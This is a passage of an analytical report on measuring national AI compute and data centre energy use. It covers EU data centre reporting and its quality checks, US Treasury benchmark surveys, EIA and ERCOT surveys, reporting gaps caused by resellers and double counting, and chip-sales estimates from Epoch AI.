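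A statistical office would normally send a reminder, then call, then issue a formal notice and finally impose a fine. The Commission sent reminders and worked through trade associations, and some national schemes include penalties. Fines seem necessary as a last resort, because American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until regulators began to enforce it.

Staff should follow up with the largest firms first. If 500 holders with 100 chips each and one holder with 100,000 chips all fail to answer a compute survey, one successful phone call to the large holder would account for two thirds of the unreported chips. For the same reason, officials should calculate the response rate by compute as well as by number of firms. The EU's 35% response rate gives a 600-kilowatt server room the same weight as a 100-megawatt campus.

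The second round covered 2024, with reports due on 15 May 2025. Operators could no longer omit energy and water figures on the grounds that they lacked the technical means to measure them. But Uptime Intelligence's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that the release of the 2024 data renewed concerns about quality. It says that worries about confidentiality compromised this round, and that the problems it found in the reporting process remain unresolved.

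### Testing the answers

The consultants checked the first-round data in several ways. They counted an answer as invalid if it was blank, or if it was zero where zero made no sense. They then compared related answers, checking, for example, that a site had not reported more energy use for its IT equipment than for the whole site.

| Question | Valid answers | Passed the comparison |
|---|---|---|
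| Total energy | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Energy used by IT equipment | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Installed IT power | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Water input | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Energy from back-up generators | 78.1% | 98.8% |
| Average temperature of waste heat | 73.2% | 100% |

These percentages make the data look better than it is. The figures for valid answers are simple averages of 20 countries' percentages, so Malta's one report counts as much as Germany's 335. They leave out the Netherlands, where 31 of the 85 reports don't appear in any size category, mostly because they gave no installed power. The comparisons are also easy to pass. An operator who entered both energy figures in the wrong unit would pass, because the IT figure would still be smaller than the total.

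Ratios catch more errors. The most revealing test calculated full-load hours, the time the equipment would need at full power to use the energy reported:

full-load hours = energy used in the year (kWh) / installed power (kW)

Dividing a site's annual energy use by the power of its equipment gives its full-load hours, which can't exceed 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A site with 2,000 kilowatts of equipment that used 10 million kilowatt-hours has 5,000 full-load hours. If the operator entered the power in megawatts, as 2, the result would be 5 million hours, and if they entered the energy in megawatt-hours, as 10,000, it would be 5 hours. The consultants flagged 183 data centres on this test, typically for results below 50 or above 8,760 hours.

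They also flagged 94 sites for power usage effectiveness (PUE), 80 for power per square metre and 42 for water use. PUE is a site's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. The report says that 151 sites had at least one doubtful value and concludes that around 80% of the data are reliable. The figure of 151 must be wrong, because 183 of the 770 sites failed the full-load test alone, which means that at least 24% had a doubtful value.

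A few bad entries can distort an average. The average installed IT power was 17,075 kilowatts and the median was 1,287. The average figures for power and energy imply that the equipment ran for the equivalent of 905 hours at full load, about a tenth of the year, while the medians imply about 4,200 hours. Some operators probably entered their power in the wrong unit. Unusual values can also be correct. A new site, for example, may run its cooling for months with almost no servers, which gives it a very high PUE.

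The EU portal had no automatic checks in the first round, so nobody saw a warning when typing in an impossible figure. The Commission plans to add hard limits, which block an entry, and soft limits, which ask the operator to confirm it. Some national portals already had hard limits. The distinction matters because a hard limit on merely unusual values would force honest respondents to enter false ones. Similar tests would work for a quarterly compute report:

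| Test | Example of a failure | Likely cause | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours do not exceed chips × hours in the quarter | 10,000 chips and 216 million chip-hours | An extra digit | Hard |
| TPP per chip matches the chip model | H100s at 7,900 TPP each | The 16-bit speed multiplied by 8 | Hard |
| Hours sold do not exceed hours owned plus hours rented from others | 3 million sold, 2 million available | A missing supply contract | Hard |
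| The site's electricity could run the chips | 10,000 H100s at a site drawing 3 megawatts | Chips in storage or at another site | Soft |
| The change since the last report is plausible | A fall from 50,000 chips to 5,000 | A subsidiary left out, or a real sale | Soft |

Letting respondents' own software send the figures would prevent many typing errors. The EU regulation requires the database to have an interface for this, but in 2025 operators were still asking for automated submission and for uploads in common spreadsheet formats. A cloud provider could send chip-hours directly from its billing system, but any mistake in that system, such as a customer recorded in the wrong country, would also enter the statistics.

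### Errors that look plausible

A range check would not detect that a firm with 10,000 chips had reported 8,000. To find out how common such errors are, officials need an independent measurement. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for the US Toxics Release Inventory. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of various toxic chemicals they release, and the law lets them estimate the amounts without taking new measurements. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the releases to air that factories reported with the concentrations recorded by the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. The factories reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar falls.

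They also examined the first digits of the figures. In many kinds of data, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, a pattern called Benford's law. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not, which suggests that some factories reported those chemicals inaccurately.

An air monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from factories too small to report, and weather affects its readings, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular factory misreported. Digit patterns are a weak test for chip counts, because firms buy chips in fixed batches such as racks of 72. A compute site's electricity readings can be compared with its report more directly than an air monitor's readings can be compared with a factory's, because the electricity meter measures only that site.

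Officials can audit a firm if its meter readings and report differ, or if it is very large. To support audits, the EU regulation requires operators to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. A compute scheme could require firms to keep purchase invoices, chip serial numbers and the logs that show which customer had which machines. Auditors should also check some reports at random, because audits of suspicious reports alone can't show how accurate the others are. If they checked 50 random reports out of 1,000 and found 5 with serious errors, the share with serious errors among all 1,000 would probably be between 3% and 22%.

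The EU's own reports may become less accurate as more depends on them. Under a regulation the Commission published in September 2026, the EU database will give every reporting site a public label by August 2027. Sites with a PUE of 1.15 or less will get an A, and those above 1.9 will get a G, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards, which it expects to adopt in the second quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). An operator with a PUE of 1.16 would then have a reason to report 1.15. If many did so, an unusual number of sites would appear exactly on the boundary. The regulation gives national authorities time to check the reports before the database issues the labels, and they could begin with those sites.

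### Secrecy and publication

Firms are more willing to report if they trust officials to keep the figures secret, and people in the EU disagree about whether officials should do so. The directive requires operators to publish information about their sites, except where the law protects business secrets. But the Commission's 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all figures for individual data centres confidential.

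Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had both proposed this clause and the Commission had adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars consulted for the investigation said the clause might breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Early in 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the data secret.

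The Netherlands had already passed a law requiring publication, and posted all the forms operators filed in 2024. Operators told the Uptime Institute they feared other countries would follow. France, Spain and Italy read the directive as requiring operators to publish each site's figures on their own websites, according to DIGITALEUROPE, which wants the Commission to rule that out.

Publishing each operator's figures could either harm or improve data quality. People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. But publication lets outsiders find mistakes that a national total would hide. The Uptime Institute learned from the Dutch forms that Microsoft and Google had submitted incomplete or incorrectly completed reports for data centres they own and run themselves, so tenants could not be to blame.

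The case for secrecy is stronger for compute. DIGITALEUROPE objects to publishing a site's electricity use because competitors could work out its computing capacity, and a chip count would reveal it directly. The public also has a claim under environmental law to pollution data but not to a company's chip inventory. Random audits with published results could replace much of the outside scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

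Removing names, which the Uptime Institute suggests as a compromise, would not protect the largest sites, because anyone could recognise the only 200-megawatt campus in a small country. Totals can also reveal individual firms' figures. The EU does not publish results for groups of fewer than three data centres, but compute is so concentrated that this rule would often not be enough to protect them. Suppose three firms in a country report 90,000, 5,000 and 5,000 chips, and the government publishes the total of 100,000. Either small firm could subtract its own chips and conclude that the largest firm has at most 95,000, which is within 6% of the truth. Officials should therefore also withhold any total that one or two firms dominate. They must then withhold a second figure, or readers could work out the missing one by subtraction.

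The new EU labels will make some figures public for each site. The rest, including total electricity use, stays confidential, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

A compute agency should publish more about the quality of its data than about individual firms. With each total, it should give the response rate by compute, the share of the total it estimated and the number of reports that failed each check. To its credit, the Commission published tables of this kind in its study, and without them outsiders could not have noticed that the study's count of doubtful sites was too low. The agency should also label early totals as provisional and revise them on a fixed date. If reports arrived as late as they did in the EU's first round, a total published at the deadline would omit some of the largest holders.

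## Using benchmark surveys to correct routine reports

Checks and audits can correct the reports firms file, but they can't reveal how much compute belongs to firms that file nothing. To fill this gap, statisticians run a benchmark survey, asking many more respondents for much more detail about a single date. They compare the result with the routine reports for that date and revise the series to match. The US Treasury has run such surveys of cross-border securities in their modern form since 1974, which provides a long record of how large the corrections can be.

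### The Treasury's surveys

The Treasury runs one set of surveys on the American securities that foreigners own and another on the foreign securities that Americans own. Each set has a full benchmark survey every five years and a smaller one in each of the four years between.

| What the survey measures | Every five years | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| US securities owned by foreigners | Form SHL | Form SHLA |
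| Foreign securities owned by Americans | Form SHC | Form SHCA |

In the survey of Americans' foreign securities, a firm must report its holdings if it owns at least $200 million of them or keeps that much for others, a fifth of the threshold for the monthly SLT form. About 754 firms respond in a benchmark year and about 231 in the other years, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Survey of U.S. Ownership of Foreign Securities* (2025). The 754 include about 59 that file only to confirm that they are below the threshold. The survey in the other years goes mainly to the firms that reported most in the last benchmark. The one for the end of 2024 had 174 respondents, which had accounted for 96.9% of the holdings in the 2021 benchmark, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of Foreign Securities* (2025). Benchmarks follow a five-year schedule, and the next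 will cover the end of December 2026.

Custodians list every security separately on the surveys, so staff can look up each security's price and issuer, compare what different custodians reported for it, and check each custodian's list against the one from the year before.

The March 2000 survey of foreign holdings produced 2.2 million records. Staff removed 133,058 of them, mostly because they were foreign or short-term securities that did not belong in the survey, according to Griever, Lee and Warnock's *The U.S. System for Measuring Cross-Border Investment in Securities*. The removed records were worth $255 billion, about 7% of the final total. If the custodians had filed only totals, staff would have had little chance of noticing these errors.

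The survey of Americans' foreign securities also lets staff check custodians against their clients' reports. Pension funds, insurers and other large investors don't have to list securities they hold through an American custodian, but they must name the custodian and report the amount they entrusted to it. Any custodian they name has to report, even if it was missing from the Treasury's list. Staff can also add up the amounts investors reported for each custodian and compare the total with the custodian's own report.

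In the years between benchmarks, the Treasury estimates the holdings of the firms it leaves out of the survey. Many of them file the monthly form, which gives their holdings by country but not by currency or maturity. Staff therefore create artificial securities worth the missing amounts and give them the characteristics of the securities that similar firms hold. For 2024, these came to $345 billion, or 2.2% of the $15.8 trillion total. Dividing the 174 surveyed firms' holdings by the 2021 share of 96.9% would have added about $495 billion. The two methods differ by about 1% of the total because the 174 firms account for nearly all the holdings.

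### How large the corrections have been

Until 2011 the monthly forms did not record holdings of long-term securities, so economists projected them forward from the last survey. Griever and colleagues did this for two periods and compared the results with the next survey.

| Holdings, in billions of dollars | Estimated from monthly data | Measured by the survey | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
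| US securities owned by foreigners, March 2000 | 4,172 | 3,576 | 17% too high |
| of which debt | 2,277 | 1,865 | 22% too high |
| of which shares | 1,895 | 1,711 | 11% too high |
| Foreign securities owned by Americans, December 1997 | 1,477 | 1,755 | 16% too low |

The first estimate had been running for just over five years and the other for less than four. The error in shares is small given that US share prices had risen 240% in the meantime. The error in debt is harder to excuse, and the survey could not identify its cause. Griever and colleagues suggest that the monthly data may have missed the principal that mortgage-backed bonds repay each month, that traders may have counted some bonds twice when they lent them out, and that firms may not have reported bonds that matured.

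Estimates of Americans' foreign holdings were probably too low because investors were increasingly buying abroad without an American broker, so nobody reported the purchases. A compute reporting scheme that relies on domestic cloud providers would likewise miss compute that domestic firms rent directly from foreign providers.

The Commerce Department uses the survey results in its accounts of American investment abroad and foreign investment in the United States. According to the U.S. Treasury Department, past surveys led to "significant revisions" of these accounts, including the estimated current account deficit. When an error builds up over years, statisticians usually spread the correction over the whole period, because a sudden jump in the month of the survey would look like a real event. Spread evenly over the 63 months to March 2000, the $596 billion error comes to about $9.5 billion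 a month.

The Treasury had surveyed Americans' holdings of foreign securities only twice, in 1994 and 1997, when a review of the whole reporting system recommended annual surveys. One reason was that both surveys had found more holdings than the monthly data implied. The Treasury has collected the figures every year since December 2003.

### What a survey of custodians can't repair

A benchmark survey can add the holdings of small firms, correct wrong values and reset a series that has drifted. It can't identify an owner behind a foreign custodian, because most of its respondents are the same custodians that file the routine reports. In the March 2000 survey, the Treasury also could not assign $366 billion, a tenth of the total, to any country, mainly because owners of unregistered bonds didn't have to identify themselves.

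Custodial bias is much less of a problem in the survey of Americans' foreign securities. That survey records where each security's issuer is resident, which staff can look up from the security itself. Griever and colleagues say this country breakdown "should be completely accurate". Similarly, a detailed survey of compute should get chip models, owners and sites nearly right, but surveying more data centres would not reveal many more ultimate users.

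Surveying owners in their own countries helps. The first round of the IMF's coordinated survey, for the end of 1997, found an extra $750 billion of cross-border holdings.

### Scaling up, and how the factor goes out of date

The simplest way to use a benchmark survey is to scale up later reports, as agencies do in cut-off sampling, by this factor:

factor = survey total / routine total for the same date

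Suppose a survey finds 1,000 units of compute on a day when routine reports show 850. The reports cover 85% of the total, so officials multiply later reports by about 1.18 (1,000 / 850). Two years later, the routine reports show 2,000, so officials estimate a total of 2,353. But smaller firms, which don't file, have grown faster than the firms that do, and coverage has fallen to 75%. The true figure is 2,000 / 0.75, or 2,667, so the estimate is about 12% too low. Officials would announce that compute had risen by 135% when it had risen by 167%.

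The size of the error depends only on how much coverage has changed:

error = coverage now / coverage at the survey − 1

In the example, that is 0.75 / 0.85 − 1, or −11.8%. The error depends on the difference between the growth rates of reporting and non-reporting firms. If both groups grew tenfold, the old factor would still be right. The difference is likely to be larger in a young industry with many new firms.

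In the example, the compute of reporting firms grew by 53% a year, from 850 to 2,000, while that of other firms more than doubled each year, from 150 to 667. The table shows what would happen if both rates continued, and also shows a mature industry in which reporting firms' compute grows by 5% a year and other firms' by 10%.

| Years since the survey | Coverage, fast-growing stock | Error | Coverage, mature industry | Error |
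|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 5% too low | 84% | 1% too low |
| 2 | 75% | 12% too low | 84% | 1% too low |
| 3 | 69% | 19% too low | 83% | 2% too low |
| 5 | 54% | 37% too low | 82% | 4% too low |

A government that can accept an error of about 5% could survey the mature industry every five years but would have to survey the fast-growing one every year.

Coverage can also rise. If it had risen to 90% in the example, the true total would be 2,222 and the estimate would be 6% too high. For AI compute, nobody can be sure in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. The five largest owners were gaining share up to the end of 2025, but the recent growth in Nvidia's sales to smaller customers may mean the trend has reversed. Officials therefore can't correct the estimate by adding a few percent each year.

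Officials can also use a new survey to revise earlier estimates. Suppose the routine reports for year one showed 1,300, and officials published an estimate of 1,529 by assuming 85% coverage. If the survey in year two shows that coverage was 75%, they can assume that it fell steadily, put it at 80% in year one, and revise that year's estimate to 1,625.

Surveys also take time to process, and the U.S. Treasury Department releases its survey results eight to ten months after the date they describe. In the example, true compute grows by 63% a year, so it would be about 44% higher by the time a survey is nine months old. The survey total would then be too old to use as a current figure, but its ratio to the routine reports for the same date would still be fairly accurate. Estimating current compute therefore requires both routine reports and benchmark surveys, with a routine report for the same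 date as each survey.

### The US data centre energy survey

No country runs a benchmark survey of AI compute. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, is developing the nearest equivalent, a survey of data centres' energy use.

The agency began cautiously because an earlier attempt had failed. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but two companies sued, arguing that the survey was rushed and invasive, and the agency halted it, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. On 25 March 2026, the agency launched pilot studies of data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and asked each to report on at least one of its sites there. Companies in Texas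 and Washington state received online questionnaires, and agency staff interviewed the others in person. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, the site, its servers and its cooling.

Answering was voluntary. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that it wanted answers by May, and that it would then run a second round in at least three more states with a better questionnaire. It expected to finish both rounds by 30 September and planned to develop a mandatory national survey after that. To keep the burden low, it asked companies only some of the questions, depending on where their data centres were.

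The pilots couldn't produce a total for any state even if all 196 companies answered, because a company with 30 data centres could meet the request by describing one, and the agency doesn't know whether that one is typical. The pilots were meant to find out which questions operators can answer, a step the EU largely skipped. The agency says the data won't be official statistics.

On 27 November, the agency proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives these details:

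| Feature | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Sites covered | IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt |
| Respondents | About 1,400 |
| Frequency | Once a year, starting in 2027 with data for 2026 |
| Estimated time | 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours per response |
| Publication | Totals only |
| Comments close | 26 January 2027 |

The proposal still needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It's also unclear whether firms would have to answer. In April, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, described the agency's planned survey as compulsory. But according to Voltgrid News, the November notice doesn't state that responses would be mandatory or list the questions. Voltgrid News also found no published results from the pilots, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 196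 companies answered or which questions they struggled with.

The agency's survey counts a group of buildings that share power and cooling as a data centre facility, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. This makes sense for measuring electricity use, but one such campus could contain many tenants' chips.

An annual survey suits the data centre industry because it is growing quickly. US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of about 20% a year. Its projection is based on shipments of servers and other equipment and on models of how much power each device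 uses, without a survey of operators. If the survey and the model agreed for 2026, both would be more credible, since they would be unlikely to contain the same errors.

The energy survey could at most support a rough check on chip counts, since most data centres do other work besides AI. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s with their servers, so the threshold is low enough to include many small clouds. But confidentiality rules may stop the agency from sharing figures for individual sites with the officials who collect compute reports.

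### Getting firms to answer

A benchmark survey with many missing answers can be worse than no survey, because officials would scale up the routine reports by too low a factor. The Treasury's surveys are compulsory, and a firm that deliberately fails to report can be fined or its staff imprisoned.

Texas recently showed that other kinds of pressure can be effective. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres to connect to the state's main power grid until regulators had audited them. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that the grid's operator, ERCOT, sent a survey to 461 projects, of which 247 had asked for at least 75 megawatts and 214 for 25 to 75 megawatts. The survey had more than 250 questions, including some about ownership and controlling interests, and required respondents to confirm that their answers were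 accurate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). ERCOT said it would tell the governor and the state regulator which projects hadn't responded.

By early December, 95% had answered ERCOT's survey, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The response rate for the EU's first round of data centre reports was about 35%, and developers in Texas had ignored an earlier state survey on water. ERCOT probably got more responses because many of the projects were waiting for a grid connection. Only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, so the response rate might have been much lower if ERCOT had required publication.

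The Texas survey is not a benchmark, however, because it includes many unbuilt projects and ERCOT doesn't expect to finish the audit until 10 December. A government that copied it would also lose most of its leverage over sites that are already connected.

### A benchmark survey of compute

A compute survey could copy much of the Treasury's method. For example, a country's routine scheme might require quarterly reports from every corporate group with more than 10,000 chips.

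To build the population list for a benchmark survey, officials would start with the register for routine reports and add smaller firms. They would need to check any lists they used. In a Harvard-led study of the largest American data centres, researchers using satellite images and building maps could confirm only 403 of 675 candidate sites from a commercial database, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. Requests for grid connections give names and sizes, but the Texas list only included requests of at least 25 megawatts, enough for about 17,000 H100s.

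No list of respondents made in advance will be complete, so officials should ask every respondent to name the clouds it rents from, the data centres where it keeps its own machines and, if it runs a building, its tenants. They would then send a form to anyone named who is not on the list, as the Treasury does for missing custodians in its survey.

Respondents should list their chips by model and site, just as respondents to a securities survey list each security. The survey date should be the last day of a quarter, so that the answers can be compared with a routine report.

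| Question | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of chips of each model at each site | Wrong TPP figures, or chips reported at two sites |
| Chips delivered but not yet running | Firms using different definitions of "installed" |
| Chip-hours rented from each provider, at home and abroad | Clouds missing from the register, and rentals that no domestic firm reports |
| Chip-hours rented to each large customer, with its ultimate parent | Customers recorded under a reseller's name or country |
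| Electricity used at each site | Chip counts that are too high for the power available |

The question about providers would improve on the routine reports the most. If customers said they had rented 9 million chip-hours from a cloud that reported selling them 7 million, officials would know that something was missing. The question would also give officials their first figure for compute that domestic companies rent abroad. But a foreign reseller's customers would remain hidden unless its government ran a similar survey and shared the totals.

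**The sample of small holders.** All the large groups should answer the survey, but a random sample of smaller firms is enough. Suppose the large groups hold 2 million chips and the list contains 1,200 smaller firms. Officials survey 200 of the smaller firms and find an average of 400 chips each, with a standard deviation of 800. The estimate for all 1,200 would be 480,000 chips, with a 95% margin of error of about 120,000. That margin is large for the smaller firms alone, but it is only about 5% of the national total of 2.48 million. Leaving the smaller firms out would make the total 19% too low.

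Officials could reduce the margin of error by splitting the smaller firms into size groups and sampling more heavily from the larger ones. They should also keep following up with sampled firms that don't reply. If the 50 busiest of the 200 didn't return the form, the average would be too low, and the margin of error would not reflect that bias.

The U.S. Treasury Department surveys more than three times as many firms in a benchmark year as in other years, but it estimates that total reporting time rises by only 65%, from about 56,800 hours to about 93,500, because small firms have little to list. An average custodian needs 361 hours for its detailed report in a benchmark year, but a cloud provider with a few chip models would probably need far less.

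Five years between benchmark surveys would be too long for AI compute. Officials should survey a sample of small holders every year at first, because coverage is most likely to change among them. Large groups already file every quarter, so they could answer the full list of questions every second year. If two or three surveys in a row gave almost the same scaling factor, officials could lengthen the interval. They should run a survey early if the routine total doubles or if a change in the reporting threshold alters who has to file.

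## Estimating the gap between reported and actual compute

Even if cloud providers accurately reported their customers' use, reported compute would differ from actual compute because some chips belong to firms that are not cloud providers and some of the providers' customers are resellers. To illustrate how much each could matter, this section uses a hypothetical country with 1,000,000 AI chips, all H100s running in data centres on the last day of the year.

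| Owner | Chips | Reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | 700,000 | Yes |
| Large developers | 150,000 | Yes |
| Small owners | 100,000 | No |
| Tenants of colocation centres | 50,000 | No |

The cloud providers use 100,000 of their chips for their own work and rent out the other 600,000. Resellers rent 150,000 of those and pass them on to their own customers.

### What the reports would show

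A scheme that covered only what cloud customers use would record 600,000 chips, 40% below the actual total. It would leave out the chips that cloud providers use themselves and those that large developers own. If both groups also report those chips, as the table assumes, the recorded total rises to 850,000. The coverage gap is the remaining 150,000 chips, which belong to small owners and colocation tenants and make up 15% of the country's compute.

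The breakdown by user would be less accurate. The providers would name resellers as the users of 150,000 chips, a quarter of all the chips they rent out. This wouldn't affect the total, but a developer that rented 40,000 chips from each of three resellers would be missing from the reports despite being one of the country's largest users.

Officials might respond by making the resellers report as well. The resellers would then report 150,000 chips that the providers had already reported, bringing the official total to 1,000,000. That total would be correct, but only because the 150,000 chips counted twice offset another 150,000 that are missing. Even a perfect outside estimate of the total would not reveal these errors.

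The match would also be temporary. If resellers expanded from 150,000 chips to 250,000 the next year and nobody installed a new chip, the official total would rise to 1,100,000, and the government would wrongly report 10% growth.

Careful analysts also sometimes count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's ownership database for a time included Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle and in the "Other" category, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. This inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. The correction in April 2026 brought the total into line with Epoch AI's separate database of chip sales.

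### Changing one assumption at a time

All the cases in the next table follow from one equation:

reported total = actual total − missing chips + extra chips

Extra chips are chips that are counted twice or belong in another country's total. Each row changes one thing about the original scheme, in which providers and large developers report and resellers don't.

| Change | Reported total | Missing | Extra | Wrong or unknown user |
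|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| A lower threshold brings in small owners with 60,000 chips | 910,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Look-through identifies the users of 120,000 resold chips | 850,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Resellers also report | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000, also listed once correctly |
| A cloud provider includes 50,000 chips it owns abroad | 900,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
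| Providers report the hours customers used, not those they reserved | 700,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 112,500 |

A lower threshold reduces only the coverage gap. It wouldn't cover the colocation tenants if the building's operator had to file, because the operator may not know what the tenants own. If some of the newly reporting firms were small resellers, it could also introduce double counting.

Look-through, or tracing resellers' customers, reduces only the attribution error, so a government that spent its whole budget on it would still have a total that was 15% too low.

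A corporate group's worldwide figure includes chips in other countries, which makes the gap between reported and actual domestic compute look smaller than it is. The reporting form therefore has to include the number of chips in each country.

Renting across borders also makes the number of chips in a country differ from the number its companies use. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 chips, foreign customers use 200,000 of them, and its own companies rent 80,000 abroad. Its companies then use 880,000 chips. Domestic providers can report the 200,000 if they know their customers' nationality. They know nothing about the 80,000, which only the companies themselves or a foreign government could report.

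The bottom row assumes that customers use 75% of the hours they reserve, so officials who convert used hours back into chips get 450,000 instead of 600,000. The 150,000 missing chips are in the country and belong to firms that report. The total would also fall in a slump, as customers left more machines idle. Counting reserved hours can overstate the total if a provider rents a customer's idle chips to somebody else, because both customers' hours would count.

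### When there would be no gap

The national total would be right if every owner of AI chips in the country, including foreign owners, had to report, and only owners' reports counted towards it. Owners would also have to use the same date and the same definition of an installed chip, and leave out chips they own abroad. The breakdown by user would be right if each provider also knew who directed the work on every chip it rented out, which requires either complete look-through or a market without resellers.

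The conditions for reported compute to match actual compute would be much stricter if only cloud providers filed, and only on their customers. Nobody else could own AI chips, and the providers could use none for their own work. A small country where one cloud company ran every AI data centre might come close to meeting these conditions. The United States could not, because Google and Meta run much of their AI work on their own machines.

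If a survey has measured the share of compute below the reporting threshold, officials can scale up the reported total to account for it. If that share stays constant, even the unadjusted figures will give the right growth rate. But officials can't tell from the reports alone whether these conditions hold, so they need figures from somebody other than the respondents.

### Counting chips from sales

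The companies that sell the chips are the best outside source for the total. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but does not regularly publish how many chips it sold. According to the *Methodology* for its sales database, Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting the revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and dividing each model's share by an estimated average price.

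The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue outside China up to October 2025 to the H100 and H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that allowed a rare check of the method. He said that, again excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips up to that October. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but the model's estimate of total compute is about 7% too low because a Blackwell chip provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s.

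More information is public about Nvidia than about any other company. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's own chips, for which it relies on indirect evidence and a few analysts. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

Errors of this size matter a lot for measuring a reporting gap, because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers. In the invented country, the reports show 850,000 chips:

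| Error in the outside estimate | Estimated total | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| 15% too low | 850,000 | 0 |
| 15% too high | 1,150,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.5 times too high | 1,500,000 | 650,000 |

An outside estimate accurate to within 15% could show that a reporting scheme is missing half of a country's compute, but it couldn't distinguish a 15% gap from no gap. To measure a gap that small, officials would need chip sellers' unit counts for each country.

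### Chips that nobody is using yet, or any longer

Sales figures also include chips that are not running. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. Even if every operator worldwide had reported its running chips accurately, the total would therefore have been 20–40% below sales.

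The delay has a large effect because sales are growing so fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, Google's chip partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in compute to 2 million H100s and double the quarter before. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year Epoch AI measured, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

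Some of the waiting chips belong to cloud providers. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, held about 79,000 chips at the end of 2025 that it had bought but not yet switched on. Others are still with the seller. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the same date, and Epoch AI excludes it from its ownership figures.

Old chips cause the opposite problem, because Epoch AI doesn't subtract the ones that owners have retired. It puts a chip's typical life at between three and six years. When total sales to date grow by a factor g each year, the share of chips more than n years old is:

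share = 1 / g^n

With an annual growth factor g of 2.6, chips more than four years old make up about 2% of everything sold, so ignoring retirements introduces little error. If g fell to 1.3, the share would be 35%, and officials would need a record of scrapped machines.

The invented country shows how these errors add up. Its customs records give the total number of chips that have arrived:

| Step | Chips |
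|---|---|
| Imports to date | 1,200,000 |
| Recorded exports | −60,000 |
| Retired | −40,000 |
| In storage, waiting for power | −50,000 |
| Smuggled out | −50,000 |
| Running in the country | 1,000,000 |

Officials who subtracted only the recorded exports would estimate 1,140,000 chips and a gap of 290,000, almost twice the true gap. They might then spend months looking for small owners who don't exist.

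### What company accounts reveal about owners

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips. These are some of its figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Central estimate | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Its own TPU chips: 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | No range given |
| CoreWeave, including chips in storage | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
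| xAI | About 550,000 | No range given; two large data centres only |

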